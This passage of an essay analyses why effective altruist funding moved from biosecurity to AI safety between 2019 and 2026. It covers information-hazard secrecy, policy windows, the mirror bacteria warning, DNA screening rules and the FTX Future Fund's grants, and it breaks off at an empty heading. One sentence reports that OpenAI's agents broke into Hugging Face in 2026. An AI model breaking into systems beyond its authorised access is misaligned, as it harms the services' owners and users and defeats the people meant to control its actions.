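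These rules can seem strange to people from computer security. Researchers in that field break into systems, tell the company responsible about the flaw, and often publish the details about 90 days later. This works because the company can send out a fix and users can install it. The human immune system can't be updated this way, and Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that biological weaknesses will often be vastly harder to fix. This is a good reason to keep particular weaknesses secret, but a much weaker reason to keep strategy or the choice of which defences to build secret.

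Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the danger of disclosure with an imaginary weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If the design will become widely known in 10 years anyway, publishing it today lengthens the period of danger from 20 years to 30, and so increases the risk from that design by half. This raises the total risk by 2.5% of its original level, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. Bakerlee and Alexanian overstate the effect when they say it could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

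On those numbers, disclosure would be worthwhile if it led to defences that removed about 2.5% of the total risk. Snyder-Beattie and Alley estimate that most projects would each remove more than about 1%, so three additional projects might be enough. But people would have to start them because of the disclosure, and Bakerlee and Alexanian think the best projects are usually the same whether or not anyone describes the threat.

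### Why newcomers might stay away

Complaints that secrecy hurts recruitment are older than COVID-19. In *Bioinfohazards*, a post from before February 2020, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish imagined a talented biology graduate who sees hardly any discussion of the worst biological risks in EA, concludes that the community doesn't take them seriously, and goes to work on something else. They had also seen people shut down conversations about biology by mentioning information hazards, even when the information was already public.

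Replies to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 EA Forum post, described similar cases. One EA group organiser said that members, including biologists and engineers who would have suited the field, often decided biology was not an existential risk and dismissed it. Neither the members nor the organiser knew which threats worried the experts. Another reader had avoided technologies that might involve dangerous information, and pointed out that junior researchers who can't publish their work have trouble proving their ability.

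80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collected the views of 11 biosecurity experts. One said that when they entered the field, they struggled even to define the problem because colleagues would not state it. They thought secrecy meant that fewer people worked on the problem. They had also met early-career researchers outside EA who worried that their own work could be misused but did not know that anyone was trying to prevent this. Another expert said that junior staff found it demoralising not to know the reasons for their work.

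All 11 experts were at least midway through their careers, so the interviews leave out anyone whom secrecy had deterred from entering biosecurity. The group organiser's account is closer to direct evidence, but it is one person's impression. Nobody has surveyed people who considered biosecurity and then chose AI.

Even so, Bakerlee and Alexanian, who defend caution, accept part of the complaint. They answer the objection that their advice is awful for people's ability to reason about the problem with "Agreed, it's awful", and say that caution makes it harder for new people to work out what is going on.

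Longtermists may be the hardest people to recruit this way. Most people would work to prevent a pandemic that could kill a hundred million people without asking whether it could kill everyone. One commenter on the 2023 post noted that some effective altruists don't consider a risk very important unless it is existential, and people with that view want to know exactly how a pathogen could end humanity. The commenter thought that any account detailed enough to satisfy them might be too dangerous to publish.

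### A short list of approved projects

People who can't judge biological threats themselves have to rely on those who can. According to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, Open Philanthropy effectively controlled all of EA's efforts to bring people into biosecurity. Its staff were especially cautious about information hazards and had too little time to explain their reasoning in private conversations. The author, whose research Open Philanthropy funded, contrasted this with the lively online debate about AI alignment, where newcomers could read and criticise the arguments.

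A biosecurity researcher who commented on a draft of the post described a "gospel" of a few approved ideas. People kept asking whether the researcher was going to work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, though many other defences seemed worth exploring. The post's author had also started working on protective equipment out of deference to others.

One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours accused a few people of using worries about information hazards to gain a great deal of power, and said that status hierarchies were much stronger in biosecurity than in other causes. The expert also said that these people made too many mistakes to deserve so much trust, judging by the subjects where the expert could check their reasoning.

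However, the list may be short for a good reason. Masks and clean air protect against almost any airborne pathogen, so people might also choose them after an open debate. The deference is more worrying than the list, because a mistake by one or two senior people can spread through the whole field before anyone can notice it.

People in biosecurity also stayed quiet for reasons unrelated to dangerous information. The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors, replied to the 2023 post that the organisation could be much more open if it overcame obstacles such as lack of time, relationships with donors and public relations. Gregory Lewis had earlier replied to Crawford and colleagues that people in the field were often discreet because the subject was politically sensitive and a clumsy remark could alienate officials whose support they needed.

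Lewis added that biosecurity was a mature field, hard to contribute to without a lot of background knowledge. He had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, which was well below the usual experience at most of the expert meetings he attended. Even if everyone had spoken freely about threats, biosecurity would probably still have been harder to enter than AI safety.

### Comparing biological risk with AI risk

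Secrecy could also have affected how people ranked the two causes. One reader of *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* doubted that biosecurity belonged among longtermists' main causes. The reader cited a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at about one-seventh of the risk from nuclear war, while specialists put it at nearly twice the nuclear risk. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the specialists knew about threats they could not share or exaggerated a danger they had chosen to work on.

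Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that this secrecy matters much for setting priorities. Both had thought through the case for biosecurity using past weapons programmes and published experiments, and they expect that the choice between causes will rarely depend on the details of a speculative future weapon.

Researchers can sometimes judge a danger without describing an attack. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his team had wanted to know whether an attack on crops could threaten humanity's survival. Listing possible attacks would have created information hazards, so the team asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at once and none ever grew again. The researcher found that the United States could still feed its whole population, largely on bacteria grown on natural gas. The team could then give attacks on crops a lower priority.

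If this method shows that people would survive the worst imaginable case, that is reassuring whatever the attack might be. The method works less well when the finding is that they would die, because it doesn't show whether anyone could cause such a disaster.

It is also unclear whether secrecy favours AI or biosecurity. Some people dismiss a danger that nobody will explain, while others assume that the experts know something terrible. EA members surveyed at the end of 2022 rated biosecurity about level with AI, so secrecy can't have stopped them from thinking biosecurity important. It may have done more to stop them from acting on that belief, because a vague warning from experts may convince people that a problem is important without persuading them to change career.

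### What advocates could tell policymakers

Governments may want to know what defences are for before paying for them. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* gives the example of powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. Buying enough for 1% of the world's population at $500 each would cost $40 billion, not counting storage, and the respirators would last only about five years. The author thought nobody could justify spending so much without explaining in detail why ordinary protective equipment might fail.

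Cheaper equipment weakens the example. The table compares the powered respirators with the reusable masks in Snyder-Beattie's defence plan. It uses a price of $50 for the masks, near the middle of the range that *The Four Pillars* lists.

| For 80 million people | Powered respirators | Reusable masks |
|---|---|---|
| Price each | $500 | $50 |
| Total cost | $40 billion | $4 billion |
| Storage life | 5 years | 20 years |
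| Cost per person per year | $100 | $2.50 |

The masks are far easier to defend in public because they cost one-fortieth as much per year as the other equipment, though the two don't offer identical protection. Snyder-Beattie defended them on a podcast without revealing any secret threat. One reader of the 2023 post argued that natural pandemics alone could justify stockpiling basic equipment, and that the danger of laboratory accidents could justify developing better equipment. The reader thought only a very small share of policies depended on the threat of deliberate attack.

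The author also reported that advocates were already causing a backlash against EA in biosecurity by not explaining their reasons. When a reader later asked for examples, Alexanian offered several links but described them as suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader was not sure that the links supported the claim. For instance, one critic of Open Philanthropy seemed to disagree with it mainly about whether very unlikely disasters deserved so much attention, and more detail about the threats would not settle that disagreement.

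Secrecy is more clearly harmful when it keeps information from people who already work on defence. One of 80,000 Hours' experts said that the US government would not tell staff who check DNA orders about all the sequences it considered dangerous, so they have to check orders without knowing everything to look for. Another expert favoured publicising weaknesses that only governments can fix, because officials won't pay to fix problems they don't know about.

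Other experts defended caution. One was irritated by colleagues who found a frightening paper and then wrote another explaining how to misuse it. Another feared that merely confirming that a type of attack is possible could inspire someone to try it, and preferred to speak only to people who needed to know. Both objected mainly to publishing details, and neither objection would require a funder to hide its general strategy.

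### Why a constant norm might matter more after 2020

People in EA were already cautious about sharing biological information in 2019, when funding for AI and biosecurity was level. That caution stayed much the same, so it can't by itself explain why AI then overtook biosecurity, though it could explain why biosecurity didn't grow when interest in it rose.

When newcomers have to learn the important arguments in private, growth depends on how much time senior people have. Ten people who can each guide three newcomers a year will bring in 30, whether 100 people are interested or 1,000. AI safety had much more of its reasoning online, so when interest rose suddenly, newcomers could become researchers with less help from senior people. If this is right, the pandemic persuaded many EA members that biosecurity mattered, but the field had few ways to put them to work.

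This would explain only part of the shift in funding. Suppose that a more open field would have produced twice as many good projects, which is a generous guess, and that Coefficient Giving would have funded all of them. Its biosecurity budget for 2024 would have been $60 million instead of $30 million, and its ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would have been 2.8 instead of 5.6. The missing projects would explain why biosecurity funding stayed flat, but they would not explain why AI funding had roughly quadrupled since 2019.

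Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026, even as researchers were making the rules about sharing dangerous information more formal. The surviving version of Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance dates from May 2024, and *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate set of guidelines. Secrecy may have slowed biosecurity down, but it did not prevent rapid growth once a funder wanted to spend more.

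### The public warning about mirror bacteria

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) announced on 12 December 2024 that its director was among 38 scientists who had published a warning about mirror bacteria, along with a 300-page technical report. Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics had accused of excessive caution, helped support the work.

The scientists publicized the threat because well-meaning researchers, including some of the 38, had wanted to create mirror life and would probably have succeeded eventually if nobody had warned them. Making mirror bacteria was also still far beyond anyone's ability, so the warning gave little practical help to an attacker. The scientists did not think publicity was always the best response to a threat.

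The response was fast. Two of the scientists reported in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings were planned in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies had begun an independent study.

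Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the near-consensus among scientists had reduced the risk of a release by perhaps a factor of two to four. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria from 1–2% to about 0.25%, the low end of the 0.25–1% range that his figures imply. These are one person's guesses, but a reduction of even half a percentage point would be large compared with most of what longtermists hope to achieve in biosecurity.

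The warning also gave people a threat they could discuss, as Snyder-Beattie did in his reply to Thorstad. In 2023, the organiser whose group kept dismissing biosecurity had no comparable example to show its members.

By November 2025, less than a year after the detailed public warning about mirror life, only about ten people were working on the problem full-time. If secrecy had been the main thing keeping people out, the warning should have attracted many more. Biosecurity funding did rise that year, but so did AI funding, so the warning may not have been the cause. This is only one disclosure over a short period, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't bring many people into a field quickly.

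The success of this warning does not show that people should publish others, because mirror bacteria were unusually safe to discuss. No attacker could make them soon, and the scientists who might have made them by accident were willing to stop. Neither would be true of a weapon that a small group could build now.

### Whether people were scarcer than information

Snyder-Beattie's account of hiring in the same interview suggests a more basic limit on the field's growth, a shortage of people. He was looking for grantmakers who could each direct tens of millions of dollars, and for people to run new organisations. Very few of his team's grants began with an application. Because the field was so small, the staff usually had to decide what was needed, do some of the early work themselves and then find someone to take over.

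The project to supply protective masks had about three full-time staff and a temporary chief executive. Nobody worked full-time on germ-killing vapours or improvised air filters, both part of his defence plan. When he offered people a job, they often asked who would do it if they said no, and he said that "often there's no replacement."

Most of these jobs involve few secrets. Making masks cheaper or distributing them requires knowledge of factories and supply chains, not how to design a virus. About half of Snyder-Beattie's team had no background in biology. A severe shortage of people in the least secret parts of the field suggests that founders and grantmakers were scarcer than information. However, Snyder-Beattie was trying to recruit listeners, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage, and he was describing 2025 rather than the years when biosecurity funding was flat.

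Secrecy may have contributed to biosecurity's shortage of founders and grantmakers in 2025, because some people turned away from the field in 2021 when nobody would explain the danger to them. The few senior people also had to divide their time between finding projects and explaining the risks in private, whereas AI researchers could read about AI risks online.

Some experts may also have wanted the field to stay fairly small. The expert who worried most about inspiring attackers told 80,000 Hours that biosecurity needed more experts but should never be "a populous movement". None of the other 10 experts put it so plainly, and by October 2025 Snyder-Beattie was publicly inviting people into the field, including engineers, entrepreneurs and those who did not yet know what they wanted to do.

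## The opening for AI policy in 2023

In 2023 governments began to consider acting on catastrophic risk from AI. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the White House had issued an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted an international summit on its dangers. During the same period, Congress let parts of the main American pandemic preparedness law lapse. Someone whose view of the two risks had not changed could still have concluded that a year of work would achieve more in AI policy than in biosecurity policy.

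### How a policy window works

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He divided policymaking into three streams: problems, policies and politics (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis). People notice problems, experts work out proposals, and politicians gain or lose the will to act, largely independently of one another. A window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide.

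Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to design a solution (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016), so the solution usually has to exist beforehand.

A policy window temporarily raises tractability in the formula for comparing causes. An adviser may achieve little in a quiet year but a lot while a committee is drafting a bill, so a donor who expects the window to close should spend sooner. 80,000 Hours used a similar argument when it shifted its focus to AGI in 2025.

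A policy window raises the best AI budget by a smaller proportion than the best policy budget, because policy is only part of AI work. Suppose policy makes up a third of AI spending and a window doubles what policy work achieves. If returns are logarithmic and the standard for other grants stays the same, the best policy budget doubles, but the best AI budget rises by only a third. To quadruple the AI budget through policy alone, the window would have to make policy work ten times as valuable.

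### From ChatGPT to the summit

ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its release. In *A Closer Look at Federal Policy on AI*, Barkley (2024) argues that the debate that followed was the main reason for the executive order, because it brought a fringe worry about existential risk into mainstream politics.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading lab paused, but the letter got a lot of press coverage. It also angered many people who worked on AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as an early sign of a conflict between people worried about AI's existing social harms and those worried about more powerful future systems.

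The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, followed in May with a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed, as did senior people at the companies building the technology. The statement was much easier to sign than the pause letter because it contained almost no demands, while companies and many experts had opposed the letter's specific request. After the statement came out, a politician could mention extinction without sounding eccentric.

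Proposals were already circulating. On 19 April, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed colleagues at other organisations a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework that included licensing and an independent oversight body, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). But few proposals were ready. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, had published twelve ideas for American policy but called them "tentative".

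President Biden signed an AI executive order on 30 October. Several leading companies had voluntarily agreed that summer to be more open about safety testing, and GZERO Media (2023) reported that the order made this a requirement. On 1 November, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It also launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States and Japan set up their own within months.

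Neither the executive order nor the AI safety institutes needed a vote in Congress. Congress held hearings and forums all year but passed no law on catastrophic AI risk.

### Longtermists helped to open the window

Open Philanthropy was funding a policy network well before ChatGPT. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given Georgetown's technology policy centre $42 million in 2021, on top of the $55 million that launched it. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical training in government offices and think tanks. It gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million late that year, months before the extinction statement.

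By autumn 2023, the three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, played a crucial role in drafting the executive order, according to a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

Some longtermist money came before the political opening and helped create it, so the opening does not fully explain the funding. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) thought policymakers would have been slower to act without Open Philanthropy's earlier work. Open Philanthropy's critics largely agreed about its influence but considered it harmful.

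Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Representative Ted Lieu wondered why so few of the well-funded groups lobbied him about facial recognition. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with effective altruists, replied that Washington could deal with both kinds of risk. That is true in principle, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written a White House document on AI and civil rights, said that lawmakers seem to get "one shot" at a technology before they stop paying attention. If he is right, the two sides were competing for lawmakers' attention.

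Critics also suspected a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Raji argued that licensing would protect the few companies able to afford it. Moskovitz promised to give away any returns from Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said licensing would burden the largest developers and spare small ones. Many experts disputed this, but Levine's argument is stronger for the laws that states eventually passed. New York's, for example, applies its main duties only to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

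The complaint about disclosure is harder to dismiss. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought Horizon hid where its fellows' money came from. Horizon's director said the fellowship pursued no particular policies and did not select for belief in long-term AI risks. Yet Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also wrote that it valued ideological diversity. In Horizon's defence, Congress had very few staff who understood AI, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy described filling that gap as Horizon's purpose.

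Biosecurity researchers made similar complaints. Nancy Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that it had worked on large-scale threats before it received its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Berger pointed out that people had also dismissed Open Philanthropy's pandemic work as speculative until COVID-19.

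### Hiring came before the money

In the autumn of 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 kinds of position in its catastrophic risk teams. It explained the hiring by saying that its staff were turning down promising projects for lack of time, and that "the global boom of interest in AI risk" had produced more such projects (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

The kinds of role on offer were split evenly between AI and biosecurity, though. Three were in AI governance, four in technical AI safety and seven in biosecurity. An eighth listed under biosecurity was for a contractor who would study risks outside both fields. Chris Bakerlee of the biosecurity team warned applicants not to infer that biosecurity was shorter of talent, because the numbers only reflected what each team needed at the time.

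Muehlhauser's answers in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session about the jobs (Coefficient Giving, Cotra and colleagues, 2023), also suggest that the staff shortage in AI governance began before the 2023 policy opening. He had put off hiring for years because his strategy kept changing and he did not want to recruit people into jobs that might disappear. He regretted not expanding the team by 2021, and by 2022 he had far more work than he could do.

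The opening for AI policy led to little increase in grants in 2023. Berger wrote in March 2024 that spending on catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet". That spending had already grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff assessing grants only doubled. Nearly all of the spending growth came before ChatGPT's release. The figures combine AI, biosecurity and community building, so they do not show how much went to AI.

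Berger gave the political opening as a reason for future spending. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its grants on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. He cited the new legislation, the international meetings and the safety institutes as evidence that AI risk had become more tractable. He granted that AI risk no longer lacked attention, but saw little money for it from other philanthropists. The review had begun at the end of 2022, and its other reasons were his organisation's finances and the loss of another large funder. He described the public interest in AI as a more complicated consideration than either.

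The later grants probably include a good deal of policy work that the usual totals miss. In *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants in 2025, more than 60% above 2024. That implies about $300 million for 2024, roughly $100 million more than the $198 million Coefficient Giving later reported for the two causes. If the whole difference went to AI policy, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding in 2024 was about 9 to 1, not 5.6 to 1, but some of it may have gone to general community building.

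Job counts are the best evidence that the policy opening drew people into AI safety work. The growth in non-technical AI safety staff sped up around 2023, and some of the new jobs were at government bodies that had not existed in 2022, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office. But even if all of the roughly 135 government jobs in the 2025 count were new, they would be only about a fifth of the 700 jobs the field added. Most of the rest were at non-profits, which needed donors as well as political interest.

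### The pandemic law that Congress let lapse

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 authorises many of the American government's programmes for health emergencies, including the development of medicines and vaccines. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time making changes in response to recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). In January 2023 the committees responsible considered the next renewal "must-pass legislation", Axios (2023) reported. Congress had also just included several pandemic measures in a large spending bill.

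That July a House committee and a Senate committee each approved a renewal. The Senate committee's version dealt with drug shortages, but the Republican who chaired the House committee insisted on handling them separately, and her committee's vote split along party lines. In August conservative Republicans led by Chip Roy urged the Speaker not to bring any renewal to a vote unless it cut funding, set up a commission on vaccine liability and released certain COVID data.

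The law's main provisions expired on 30 September, a month before Biden signed the AI order. Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) also quotes a lobbyist who complained that House Republicans would not commit to anything. In November, more than 100 organisations, led by the Johns Hopkins centre, asked Congress to renew the law for five years, but Congress did not do so.

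Public fatigue with pandemic measures was one cause, and made any bill involving vaccines easier to attack. But the dispute about drug shortages had little to do with COVID-19, and conservatives also wanted to spend less. Biosecurity supporters needed both parties to agree on an existing set of programmes with large budgets. AI policy had no comparable history in 2023, and neither party had settled on a position.

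Congress kept funding the work through its ordinary spending bills, and the authorisation had lapsed before, so the lapse did less damage than it might appear. Supporters did lose stability and the chance to improve the law. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), a fuller renewal stalled, and Congress extended only a few powers to September 2025. On 24 November 2026, more than three years after the expiry, Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a new bill to renew the authorisation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

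In Kingdon's terms, biosecurity had a recognised problem and detailed proposals but lacked political will. A donor looking at Washington in late 2023 had good reason to think money would achieve more in AI policy.

### DNA screening in the AI order

One of the most useful biosecurity measures of these years, a stronger rule on screening DNA orders, came out of AI policy. Since 2010, the American government had recommended screening but not required it. Biden's AI order called for a framework that would make screening a condition of federal research money, because AI might help people misuse synthetic DNA.

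The White House published its framework for screening DNA synthesis on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the rules. Suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders and kept records, according to the EA Forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

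President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. That May he signed a separate order on the safety of biological research, which required officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and in June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to ask whether a new version existed (Office of Sen. Ossoff, 2026). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) described the next steps as uncertain.

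The government eventually produced a replacement. Newsroom America reported that a think tank's technology update listed a new screening policy on 23 November 2026. The policy covers federally funded scientists. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers the system workable but wants Congress to extend it to all other buyers. This gap matters a great deal because a private group planning an attack would presumably not apply for a federal grant.

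Screening also had unusual political advantages. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to support from both parties on national security grounds and from an industry that wanted common rules. This support helps explain why screening returned under a president who had revoked the order that first required it. The opening for AI policy gave biosecurity a policy that its supporters had failed to get since 2010, though the gap in enforcement lasted well over a year.

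Concerns about biosecurity also helped AI advocates. Senator Mitt Romney said Alstott's testimony, which dealt largely with biosecurity, had added to his fear of AI. But Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates had overstated the urgency of AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when early studies found little current danger.

### More tractable, or only more visible?

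By December 2024 Leicht thought advocates had attempted more than the opening allowed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the campaign had left an organised opposition. The executive order was in danger. Leicht considered the safety institutes the main success, because they built expertise without provoking much resistance, and he thought advocates should have concentrated on them.

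| Measure | 2023–2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Signed October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Launched November 2023 | Operating as the AI Security Institute |
| California AI safety law | SB 1047 vetoed, September 2024 | SB 53, a narrower law, in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | – | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal law on frontier AI | Frameworks, no law | Three major proposals pending |
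| DNA screening for federally funded research | Framework issued April 2024 | Replacement policy issued |
| US pandemic preparedness law | Main provisions lapsed September 2023 | New renewal bill introduced |

Leicht now seems somewhat too pessimistic about the states. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The failed campaign of 2024 may have helped both laws pass. But they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, which is much less than the licensing some advocates wanted in 2023.

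Congress still hasn't acted. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan, who introduced the pandemic bill, is also behind one of these. The two causes are in a similar position, except that pandemic preparedness has had a law before and has programmes that Congress still funds.

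AI policy was therefore more tractable in 2023 where a president or prime minister could act alone, and later in a few states. In Congress, it was mainly more visible. The executive order lasted less than 15 months, so a donor who treated it as a permanent gain would have greatly overestimated the value of the opportunity. But Berger's view that AI had become more tractable was reasonable in March 2024, when the order was in force and Newsom's veto had not yet happened.

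A new opening for AI policy may have come in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, urged effective altruists to act quickly, since the interest that followed ChatGPT had not lasted. One reader replied that the break-in was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Leicht had predicted that moderately harmful incidents would raise awareness regardless of what advocates did. The federal proposals of late 2026 may owe more to the break-in than to the campaigns of 2023.

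AI funding did not closely track the political prospects for AI policy. Coefficient Giving doubled its main AI budget in 2025, the year Trump revoked the order. If political prospects had been driving funding, the veto and the revocation should have slowed it. That budget probably excludes policy grants, which may have followed a different pattern, but it is also the budget that had reached 5.6 times biosecurity's in 2024. The policy opening could have affected it only indirectly, by drawing talented people and public attention to AI.

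## Concentrated funding and the collapse of FTX

Coefficient Giving needed very few people's agreement to double its AI budget, so it could do so while Washington was turning away from AI regulation. One couple supplies most of its money, and a small staff chooses the grants. For most of 2022, longtermists had a second large funder in Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. His Future Fund promised more to biosecurity than to AI, and he and his brother also spent tens of millions of dollars on pandemic politics, so biosecurity stood to lose more than AI when FTX collapsed that November.

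### How few people decide

Coefficient Giving's first big decision is how much to give to longtermist causes overall. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023) reports that these causes had received about 30% of the organization's money through 2022 and that its leaders were reconsidering that share. Raising it to 50% would have increased the longtermist budget by two-thirds, even if no one had changed their mind about AI or pandemics.

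A few managers divide the longtermist money. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, has overseen its biosecurity work since mid-2024 and its AI work since March 2025 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Single grants can also be large relative to total funding. In November 2024, Good Ventures awarded $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, equal to more than a fifth of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity total for that year.

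Donors' wishes limit how the managers can allocate money. Donors other than Good Ventures gave about 15% of the money in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025. Berger warned that these donations can't be moved freely between causes, because each donor cares about particular ones. If most new donors want to fund AI safety, AI's share will rise even if Coefficient Giving's leaders think the next dollar would do more good in biosecurity.

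Funders also need staff to make grants. Open Philanthropy's *Executive Assistant, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, an undated job notice, describes a team of five whose most obvious bottleneck was time. The team had grown to 11 by 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, but only seven had job titles suggesting that they mainly made or managed grants.

Open Philanthropy expected each senior recruit to give away at least $10 million a year, according to its October 2025 job notice, *(Senior) Program Associate, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*. At that rate, seven people would give away $70 million a year, close to the $65 million that biosecurity received in 2025. To commit $150 million by early September 2026, the same seven would have needed to average more than $21 million each in about eight months.

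AI safety was short of grantmakers as well. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024. He blamed disappointing results from earlier grants and difficulty hiring senior people, including a failed search for someone to run the programme. In 2025 the team published a list of research it wanted to fund, simplified its approval process and made more than 200 grants.

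A shortage of grantmakers therefore can't explain AI's lead unless it slowed biosecurity more than it slowed AI. It may have, because AI already had many researchers who could respond to a public call, while biosecurity grantmakers often had to find a founder and help build the organisation. Coefficient Giving says creating a new grantee initially takes far more staff time per dollar than giving more to an existing one.

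### What the Future Fund promised

The Future Fund had a team of five and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. In June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) published the only detailed account of its giving. Its staff had picked some of the grants, others came from an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, and the rest came through more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors. The fund gave each regrantor a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, mostly towards the lower end.

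| Who chose the grants | AI | Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 60 grants, $11 million | 11 grants, $1 million | $31 million |
| Open call | 15 grants, $5 million | 16 grants, $12 million | $27 million |
| Staff | 1 grant, $5 million | 3 grants, $18 million | $73 million |
| Total | 76 grants, $20 million | 30 grants, $30 million | $132 million |

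Biosecurity received $1.50 for every dollar that went to AI, but one-third of the biosecurity money was a single $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. Without that investment, the two causes would have received equal amounts.

The fund listed $34 million for effective altruism as a separate category, while Coefficient Giving includes fieldbuilding in its AI totals. If half of that $34 million had gone to bringing people into AI safety, counting it as AI funding would have put AI ahead of biosecurity, $37 million to $30 million.

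The split between AI and biosecurity depended heavily on who chose the grants. Regrantors gave AI about 11 times as much as biosecurity, while the staff gave biosecurity more than three times as much as AI, though the money came from the same fortune in the same few months. The exact ratios are unreliable, since the regrantors' $1 million is a rounded figure and the staff made only four grants in the two fields, but the difference is too large to be a rounding error.

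The regrantors probably favoured AI because the fund wanted them to use their own contacts, and far more people in EA worked on AI than on biosecurity. Many of their grants were small and went to students and people changing careers. But one regrantor found a law student who had written about the Biological Weapons Convention, and the fund approved a grant within a day. The student chose a biosecurity job over an offer from a law firm.

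The FTX Future Fund's open call turned up as many new biosecurity projects as the fund had hoped, but fewer projects in other fields than expected. The biosecurity projects included better protective equipment and ways to sterilise surfaces. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had said they made few pandemic grants because they lacked applications, but the FTX Future Fund, which was larger and advertised widely, seems to have had less trouble attracting them.

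### The Bankman-Fried brothers' pandemic politics

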